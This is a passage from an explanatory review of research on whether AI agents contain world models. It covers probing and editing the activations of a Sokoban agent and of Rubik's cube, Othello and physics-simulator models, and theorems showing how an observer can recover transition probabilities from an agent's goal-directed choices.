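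The researchers also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes that read a whole layer predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The plan is therefore more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

Bush and colleagues read the probes after every tick and saw the arrows appear. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, and several routes often grew at once. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the routes for two boxes at first led to the same target, and then one of them switched to another target.

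Another test used custom levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a reward immediately but blocks the corridor. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to five steps, which gave it extra ticks before its first move. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two waiting steps to do so when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. This fits the idea that a route has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the agent's first push.

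### Sending the agent the long way round

The arrows might still be a by-product of some other process that chooses the moves. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one by editing its internal state. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. Without an edit, the agent chose the short route.

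At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had moved that way. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with random directions of similar length:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
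|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

At most layers, even random edits sent the agent the long way in nearly a third of cases, so the control is necessary. Results also varied between the five sets of random directions, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. The gap for boxes at layer 1 is therefore modest evidence, while the gap at layer 3 is hard to explain by chance.

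The results of a further experiment are even harder to explain as a disturbance, because the edits improved the agent's play. The experiment used 200 levels like the corridor levels described above, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. The researchers added an arrow showing the agent stepping onto the target at the corridor's entrance and then into the corridor. This edit was only about the agent's path, but it could lead the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. The network had evidently connected the agent's path with where the box goes, since the agent can't walk through a square where it has left a box.

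This edit was highly successful at layer 2. Editing the box's route at the same layer worked no better than random directions, even though the probes for box routes were most accurate there. In a nine-layer version of the agent, probes for box routes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to those routes worked much better at layer 6. So the layer where a probe is most accurate is not always the layer where an edit has the most effect.

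### How the network extends a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the calculation that produces the arrows. They studied a network of the same design that had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, shown as colour images. Its three layers contain 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels hold parts of routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. A researcher can therefore read the route directly from the channel, without a probe.

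To check whether the agent needs these 59 channels, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. The agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels on 10,000 recorded steps to make the agent choose a different action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. For the channels that hold the agent's own path, channel edits succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time and probe-based edits 20.7 per cent. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels feed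 almost directly into the choice of move. They conclude that the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan, which makes a probe's direction imprecise for editing.

Because the channels are readable, the researchers could also interpret the weights between them. Pushing a box right moves it one square, so one pattern of weights copies activity in a "right" channel one square to the right to extend a route forwards from a box, and another copies it one square to the left to extend a route backwards from a target. Weaker connections between channels for different directions allow a route to turn.

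The network produces negative numbers at obstacles, and the same weights carry these back along the route, erasing it and leaving room for an alternative. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights behind this suppression to zero, both routes stayed active. They describe the weights that extend and stop routes as part of a learned transition model, which represents how each action changes the board. The network therefore contains at least a piece of a world model.

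The weights also explain why the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. Routes grow by a few squares per tick, so the shorter one generally connects box and target first and then suppresses the other. The network does not seem to measure their lengths. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer route. Connecting first is a cue that normally goes with being shorter, as the lamp goes with the berry's side, and the agent chooses badly when the longer route connects first.

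### Boxes, walls and targets

These experiments are good evidence that the agent has learned something relational about Sokoban. Its routes depend on where boxes, walls and targets are relative to one another, and it acts on those routes. But some of this generality comes from the network's design, which applies the same weights at every square. The agent therefore didn't have to learn separately that a push works the same way everywhere, though it still had to learn which way each push moves a box and that walls stop boxes.

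Bush and colleagues also show the agent's routes in levels unlike those in training. The routes connected boxes to targets on boards with five or six of each, and even on boards where the agent was missing, though the agent sometimes lost those routes later. When a new wall blocked a route during play, a different route appeared. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of the five examples. The researchers suggest it may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. These examples come from hand-built levels, so they don't show how often the agent copes with unfamiliar levels or changes during play.

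To test the agent on a larger board, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. This kept longer routes stable, and the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. The result comes from a single level, and the agent needed the change to its weights to solve it. It suggests that the rule for extending a route works at any distance, but that the strength of the signal suited the smaller boards used in training.

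It is less clear how the network represents the relations themselves, because the edits described here changed the route, which is the result of working out that a box can reach a target. Some of the 96 channels mostly mark where targets are. Editing those channels to move a target, while leaving it in place on the board, would test whether the route follows the position recorded in the channels.

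### Overwriting a Rubik's cube

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, replaced a model's internal representation of an entire puzzle's position in a single edit. They trained transformers to solve 2×2×2 or 3×3×3 Rubik's cubes. The input gives the colours of the scrambled cube, followed by the moves made so far, and the model predicts the next move of a shortest solution. The input never shows the cube after a move, so the model has to work out the current position.

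The researchers trained a probe for the colour of each square, then used the probes' directions to remove the current colours and add those of another cube. If h is the list of activations, the edit is

h′ = h − Σ (vᵢ·h / |vᵢ|²) vᵢ + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction for the current colour of square i, uᵢ is the direction for its new colour, and αᵢ sets the strength. For example, suppose there is only one square, h is (3, 1), v is (1, 0), u is (0, 1) and α is 2. Removing the old colour leaves (0, 1), and adding the new one gives (0, 3). The researchers increased each α until the probe predicted the new colour by a set margin, then rescaled the result to the original length of h.

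An edit succeeded if the model then chose a good move for the new cube. The researchers used pairs of cubes that were equally far from being solved and had no good next move in common, so an edit failed if the model still chose a good move for the original cube. An edit that only disrupted the model's choice could still succeed by chance. The smaller cube allows nine moves, at least one of which is good, so a random choice would succeed at least one time in nine.

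Some of the models were also trained to predict the colours of all the squares, either before or while they were trained to predict moves. Edits succeeded more often on these models than on those trained only to predict moves, for both sizes of cube. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that these models rely more on their internal representation of the cube. But the probes were also more accurate on these models, so the edits may have succeeded more often because they encoded the new cube state more accurately. Comparing models whose probes are equally accurate would help separate the two explanations.

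The researchers edited these models before training them by reward, so the edits don't show what a reward-trained agent uses. They found that models with more accurate probes tended to gain more from reward training. Across 41 models for each cube size, the correlation was 0.80 for the smaller cube and 0.35 for the larger. Excluding the models with the least accurate probes raised these correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. But the models differed in how much they had practised predicting the cube's colours, and that practice could have improved both the probes and the later learning.

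### One edit, then a whole trajectory

In the cube experiment, the researchers judged each edit by the model's next move. In the Sokoban experiments, the agent completed whole levels, but the researchers repeated part of the edit at every step. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (August 2026), Liu and Chen set a stricter requirement. A single edit must start an entire correct trajectory, which the model continues without help.

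Liu and Chen studied a simulator rather than an agent. It learned to predict how two circular objects move and collide in a closed arena, and its internal state consists of 192 numbers. They wanted to edit this state so that the simulator would continue as if one object's velocity had suddenly changed. To find directions in which to move the state, they compared internal states from pairs of runs that were identical until one object's velocity changed. They kept four directions and fitted a formula that calculates how far to move the state along each one, given the current scene and the requested change.

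After the edit, the simulator predicts the next 12 steps without any new observations. The researchers know the true physics, so they can compare the whole predicted path with what the changed velocity would have caused. The changed object has to move correctly, and anything the change should not affect has to stay the same. The edit also has to do better than no edit, random edits and edits with the wrong target. Liu and Chen decided in advance that the result would count as replicated if it held in two of three newly trained simulators, and it did. Edits to an object's position failed the required controls for specificity.

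This standard is much more demanding than Zhang's test of the IRIS simulator, which measured only how much the predictions changed. To apply it to the Sokoban agent, a researcher could replace the short route with the long one in the agent's plan before the first move, then stop editing. Both routes remain open on the board, so nothing the agent sees would contradict the new plan. If the agent still followed the long route to the end, its own calculations would have sustained the plan.

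### Edits that go too far

An edit can produce activations that never occur in normal play, and a network's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works. Bush and colleagues found that weak and strong edits failed more often than moderate ones. Editing extra squares along the long route helped weak edits but hurt strong ones. They attribute the failures of strong edits to activations outside the normal range. Researchers therefore need to test several strengths before concluding from a failed edit that the agent ignores a fact.

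A successful edit doesn't identify exactly what the network uses. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on lists of moves from variants of the board game Othello. They edited a model's internal board by adding probe directions and compared the results with no edit. Directions from one variant worked nearly as well on another with different rules, even for a pair of variants whose directions had an average similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means identical. They edited all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary.

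Most of this evidence comes from small networks, and the best of it comes from Sokoban, a game played on a grid. Sokoban suits the method well because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so a researcher knows where to look for information about each square. Bush and colleagues got similar preliminary results from a more common type of network without memory, but that network also kept the layout of the board.

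Bush and colleagues had more difficulty with a small version of *Pac-Man*. Using probes, they found little evidence that the agent stored the side from which it would next enter each square. The probes were better at predicting which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The agent seemed to plan towards a nearby goal, such as a pill or a ghost it could eat, and to change large parts of its route often. Bush and colleagues suspect that the facts they probed for only correlate with the ones the agent uses to plan. They did not report any edits to this agent. It will be hard to predict what an edit should do until someone identifies the facts the agent plans with.

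## What theorems infer from behaviour alone

Theorems about behaviour assume that an agent succeeds at a wide range of tasks, and their proofs show how an observer could work out the agent's environment from its choices. The observer doesn't have to guess which facts the agent's activations encode, as a researcher does before editing them.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the common use of the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. They argue that the "model" in that theorem is just a deterministic policy, which could assign the same action to every state. They prove a more definite result about world models, which they define as approximations, with limited error, of the environment's transition probabilities (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to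 a given next state).

### Agents that take goals as input

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the full state. Every state must also be reachable from every other. A single level of Sokoban doesn't meet this condition, because a box pushed into a corner stays there.

The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several simple goals in order and can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

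The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

where δ is the maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

### Finding a probability from a change of choice

Suppose the five squares of the berry world are icy. An attempt to step right from square 2 takes the agent to square 3 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. An observer who doesn't know this probability can estimate it by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives:

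- Step right now, then make ten attempts to step right from square 2, of which at most k succeed.
- Step left now, then make ten attempts to step right from square 2, of which more than k succeed.

The agent's first step commits it to one alternative. It can always return to square 2 for another attempt, because every state is reachable and the goal has no deadline. Its best possible chance of achieving the goal therefore depends only on the outcomes of the ten attempts, which behave like ten tosses of a weighted coin.

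| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.879 | Left |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.678 | Left |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.376 | Right |
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.107 | Right |

An agent with δ = 0.1 must step left when k is 7, because 0.322 is less than 90 per cent of 0.678. When k is 8, it must step right for the same reason. The observer raises k from 1 until the agent first steps right, which happens at 8. The algorithm subtracts a half from 8 and divides by the number of attempts, 10, to estimate the probability as 0.75. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state produces a full table of transition probabilities.

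With a larger δ, the agent may change its choice a little too early or too late. But the chance of k or fewer successes at the change, and the chance of k or more, must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Richens and colleagues combine this with a standard inequality on how much of a distribution can lie far from its average. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, they get

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

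Ten attempts require a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first step and two for each attempt. For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.32/18), or about 0.13. With 100 attempts, which require a depth of 201, the error is at most about 0.042.

According to the formula, even a very unreliable agent reveals the probability if it can pursue long enough goals. An agent with δ = 0.99 would need a depth of about 18,000 for the same limit of 0.042. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If p is 0.01, the limit at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is about as large as p, so the estimate could be zero, and the agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

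The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only the goals the observer gives the agent, about n per transition.

### Goals one step ahead

The observer learns much less if the agent must meet every goal with its first action. To reach square 3 from square 2, the agent only needs to know that stepping right is more likely to work than stepping left. It makes the same choice whether stepping right works 90 per cent of the time or 30 per cent, as long as stepping left never works.

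Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind do not narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability, because if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities. This is consistent with the comparing policy from the berry world, which only has to pick the better of two steps.

### Recovering a model that was already there

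To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any given state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers used a simplified algorithm that offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. It finds the lengths at which the agent switches from one to the other. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

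| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth and amount of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with more experience, which suggests it could work on imperfect agents.

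However, the researchers had built a world model into these agents. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover such a model from choices alone, but not that an agent without a built-in model would learn one.

Most of the error that remains at depth 600 probably comes from the agents' own estimates. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps give about 100 trials of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials produces an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the 0.031 in the table.

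### Changing the environment instead of the goal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a related theorem about agents that keep one goal while the environment changes. The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the rest of the environment. The environment is a causal network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, together with the probabilities involved.

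A shift changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as moving an object three squares. The agent is told which shift has occurred but gets no further training. If its expected reward stays within δ of the best possible under every shift and every random mixture of shifts, then for almost all environments an observer can recover the part of the causal network that influences the reward. The recovery is exact if the agent is optimal. For small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected.

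This proof also relies on when the agent changes its choice. Suppose an agent has to step towards a berry but can see neither the berry nor a lamp. The berry is normally on the right with probability 0.8, and the lamp is lit when the berry is on the right. The observer tells the agent that, with probability q, someone has put the berry on the left, and that otherwise someone has switched the lamp on by hand. Let r be the probability that the berry is on the right after someone switches on the lamp. Stepping right then succeeds with probability (1 − q)r, so an optimal agent changes from right to left when (1 − q)r falls below 0.5. If the agent changes at q = 0.375, r is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

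The observer then repeats the test with the lamp switched off by hand. If r is again 0.8, the lamp does not influence where the berry is. An agent that still treated the lamp as a sign of the berry's position would do badly under some of these shifts, so an agent that meets this theorem's premises can't be treating the lamp that way.

| | Many goals (2025) | Many shifts (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The goal | The environment |
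| What the agent does | Takes a series of actions that change the environment | Makes one decision that leaves the environment unchanged |
| What the agent learns beforehand | The goal | The shift |
| What an observer can recover | The chance of each next state | Which variables influence which, and the probabilities |

The 2025 theorem does not rule out the lamp shortcut. A table of transition probabilities shows that the lamp and the berry's side change together, but the table could be the same whether the berry controls the lamp or the lamp controls the berry. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In the ordinary berry world, the lamp always matches the berry's side, so no goal tests what the agent would do if they didn't match, and an agent that relies on the lamp could still meet every goal.

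### Random choices and hidden states

Two extensions from 2026 relax the 2025 theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. Without this restriction, an agent could toss a coin between the observer's two alternatives. The best achievable chances of success for the two add up to 1, so the agent would succeed half the time and always be within δ = 0.5 of the best, although its first step would reveal nothing. For the icy square with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, allowing random choices raises the upper bound on the error from 0.042 to about 0.066.

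Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and proves a version that needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternative sequences.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the failure rate on the worst goal with the average over the goals that the observer uses. This requirement is more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker. Deeper goals can make up for any δ below 1 in the original theorem, but in Nayebi's version the upper bound on the average error stays above the average failure rate, however deep the goals.

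The size of the environment matters because Nayebi averages the error over all possible next states. With 20 states, the average transition probability is 1/20, so guessing zero for every transition gives an average error of 0.05. If the agent's average failure rate is 5 per cent, the theorem guarantees no more accuracy than that guess.

Nayebi points out that when part of the state is hidden, different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal of limited depth. Recovering the hidden probabilities therefore requires further assumptions. Nayebi instead proves that an agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions, if the goals test those predictions.

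### Agents trained on one game

A standard Atari agent does not take goals as input, so an observer can't offer it the two alternatives. Its failures on altered games therefore don't contradict the 2025 theorem, and an observer can't use the theorem to infer from its high score on the original game that it has a world model.

The 2024 theorem is closer to the HackAtari tests, because freezing the opponent in *Pong* is a shift of the environment. But the theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's actions affect its environment, and a *Pong* agent's moves affect where the ball goes. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this restriction. The HackAtari agents also did not know what had changed, whereas the human players had read a description. Even if the theorem applied, a failure would not prove that the agent lacked a causal model, since an agent can plan badly with an accurate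 model.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study a case more like Atari, an agent that is optimal for a single reward. They ask how much someone who starts with no knowledge of the environment learns from seeing the agent's policy. If all environments are equally likely at the start, the answer is

information in bits = number of states × log₂(number of actions)

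In an environment with 20 states and two actions, an agent's policy shows only which action is better in each state, which amounts to 20 bits. A full description of the environment requires 760 separate probabilities, so the policy reveals only a small part of it.

This measure also can't distinguish the comparing, lamp and memorising policies in the berry world. They choose the same actions in all 14 training arrangements, so an observer who sees only those choices learns the same amount from each. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any internal model.

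They also consider the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and prefer maximising reward, which is standard in reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues had defended such goals as a natural way to express instructions, and they expect other sets of tasks would also be enough to prove the result.

### Transition tables without objects

A table of transition probabilities can be perfectly accurate without describing objects or relations. Suppose a new berry appears at random whenever the agent reaches the old one, so the berry world goes on indefinitely. With 20 arrangements and two actions, the table has 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 entries. If we numbered the arrangements from 1 to 20 at random, the table would be just as accurate, but nothing in it would show that arrangements 7 and 12 both have the berry on the right.

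A person who knows what the numbers stand for can work out the relation, but the agent may never have done so. Adding a sixth square creates ten arrangements that are not in the table, and an agent whose choices reveal all 800 entries correctly could still fail in every one of them.

Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem can prove an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. One of Nayebi's results does concern how an agent organises information. If the tests come in separate blocks, success favours keeping each block's information separate, but this doesn't show that the agent has learned a relation between objects.

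A theorem about relations would probably have to assume success on problems of any size, as planning researchers require of general policies. An agent with fixed memory can't store a separate table for every possible number of squares, so it would need a rule that applies across sizes. But that rule might not be the relation the researcher has in mind.

### What "contains" means

Researchers disagree about what to call a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as surprisingly ambiguous, since people use it for anything from a video generator to a model that predicts observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues define it precisely, but "contains" can be read in more than one way. They mean that the policy determines the transition probabilities, so an observer can calculate them from the agent's choices. They state that the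 theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows. The conference proceedings list the work as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which could more easily suggest that the agent relies on the model.

The observer could even recover accurate probabilities from an agent that never calculates them and only stores the correct first action for each goal the observer might offer. With 800 transitions and 100 values of k, the agent would need to store 80,000 actions, which is a small table for a computer.

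It is much less plausible that an agent meeting the theorem's full premise simply stores its answers. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so even at modest depths no agent could store an answer for each. The breadth of such an agent's competence, rather than the extraction itself, is therefore a good reason to expect it to use something more compact.

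Richens and colleagues also argue that the agent's activations must encode the world model, because the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations taken across many goals, but those at any one moment may carry very little of the model, because the observer estimates each probability by running the network repeatedly with different goals. A probe trained on activations from single moments could therefore fail even though the observer can recover the model from behaviour. The recovered model would count as a representation on the most permissive view that Baker and colleagues review. Stricter views would also require the information to be in a usable form, or the agent to use it.

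Richens and colleagues in turn criticise methods that look inside the network. A researcher has to supply the labels for a probe, so it may be unclear whether the agent or the probe contains the model. They also warn that tests that edit activations may be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to edits assumes that it has a causal model. This warning applies to researchers who assume the sensible response, but in the Sokoban experiments the researchers measured how often the agent took the predicted route and compared this with the effect of random edits.

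A researcher could combine the two approaches by training an agent to take goals as input, without building in a model, and using its choices to estimate the chance of stepping right on the icy square. The researcher could then look for activations that encode this chance and edit them to encode 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the agent uses that information to choose between the observer's alternatives, it should change its first step at k = 3 instead of k = 8.
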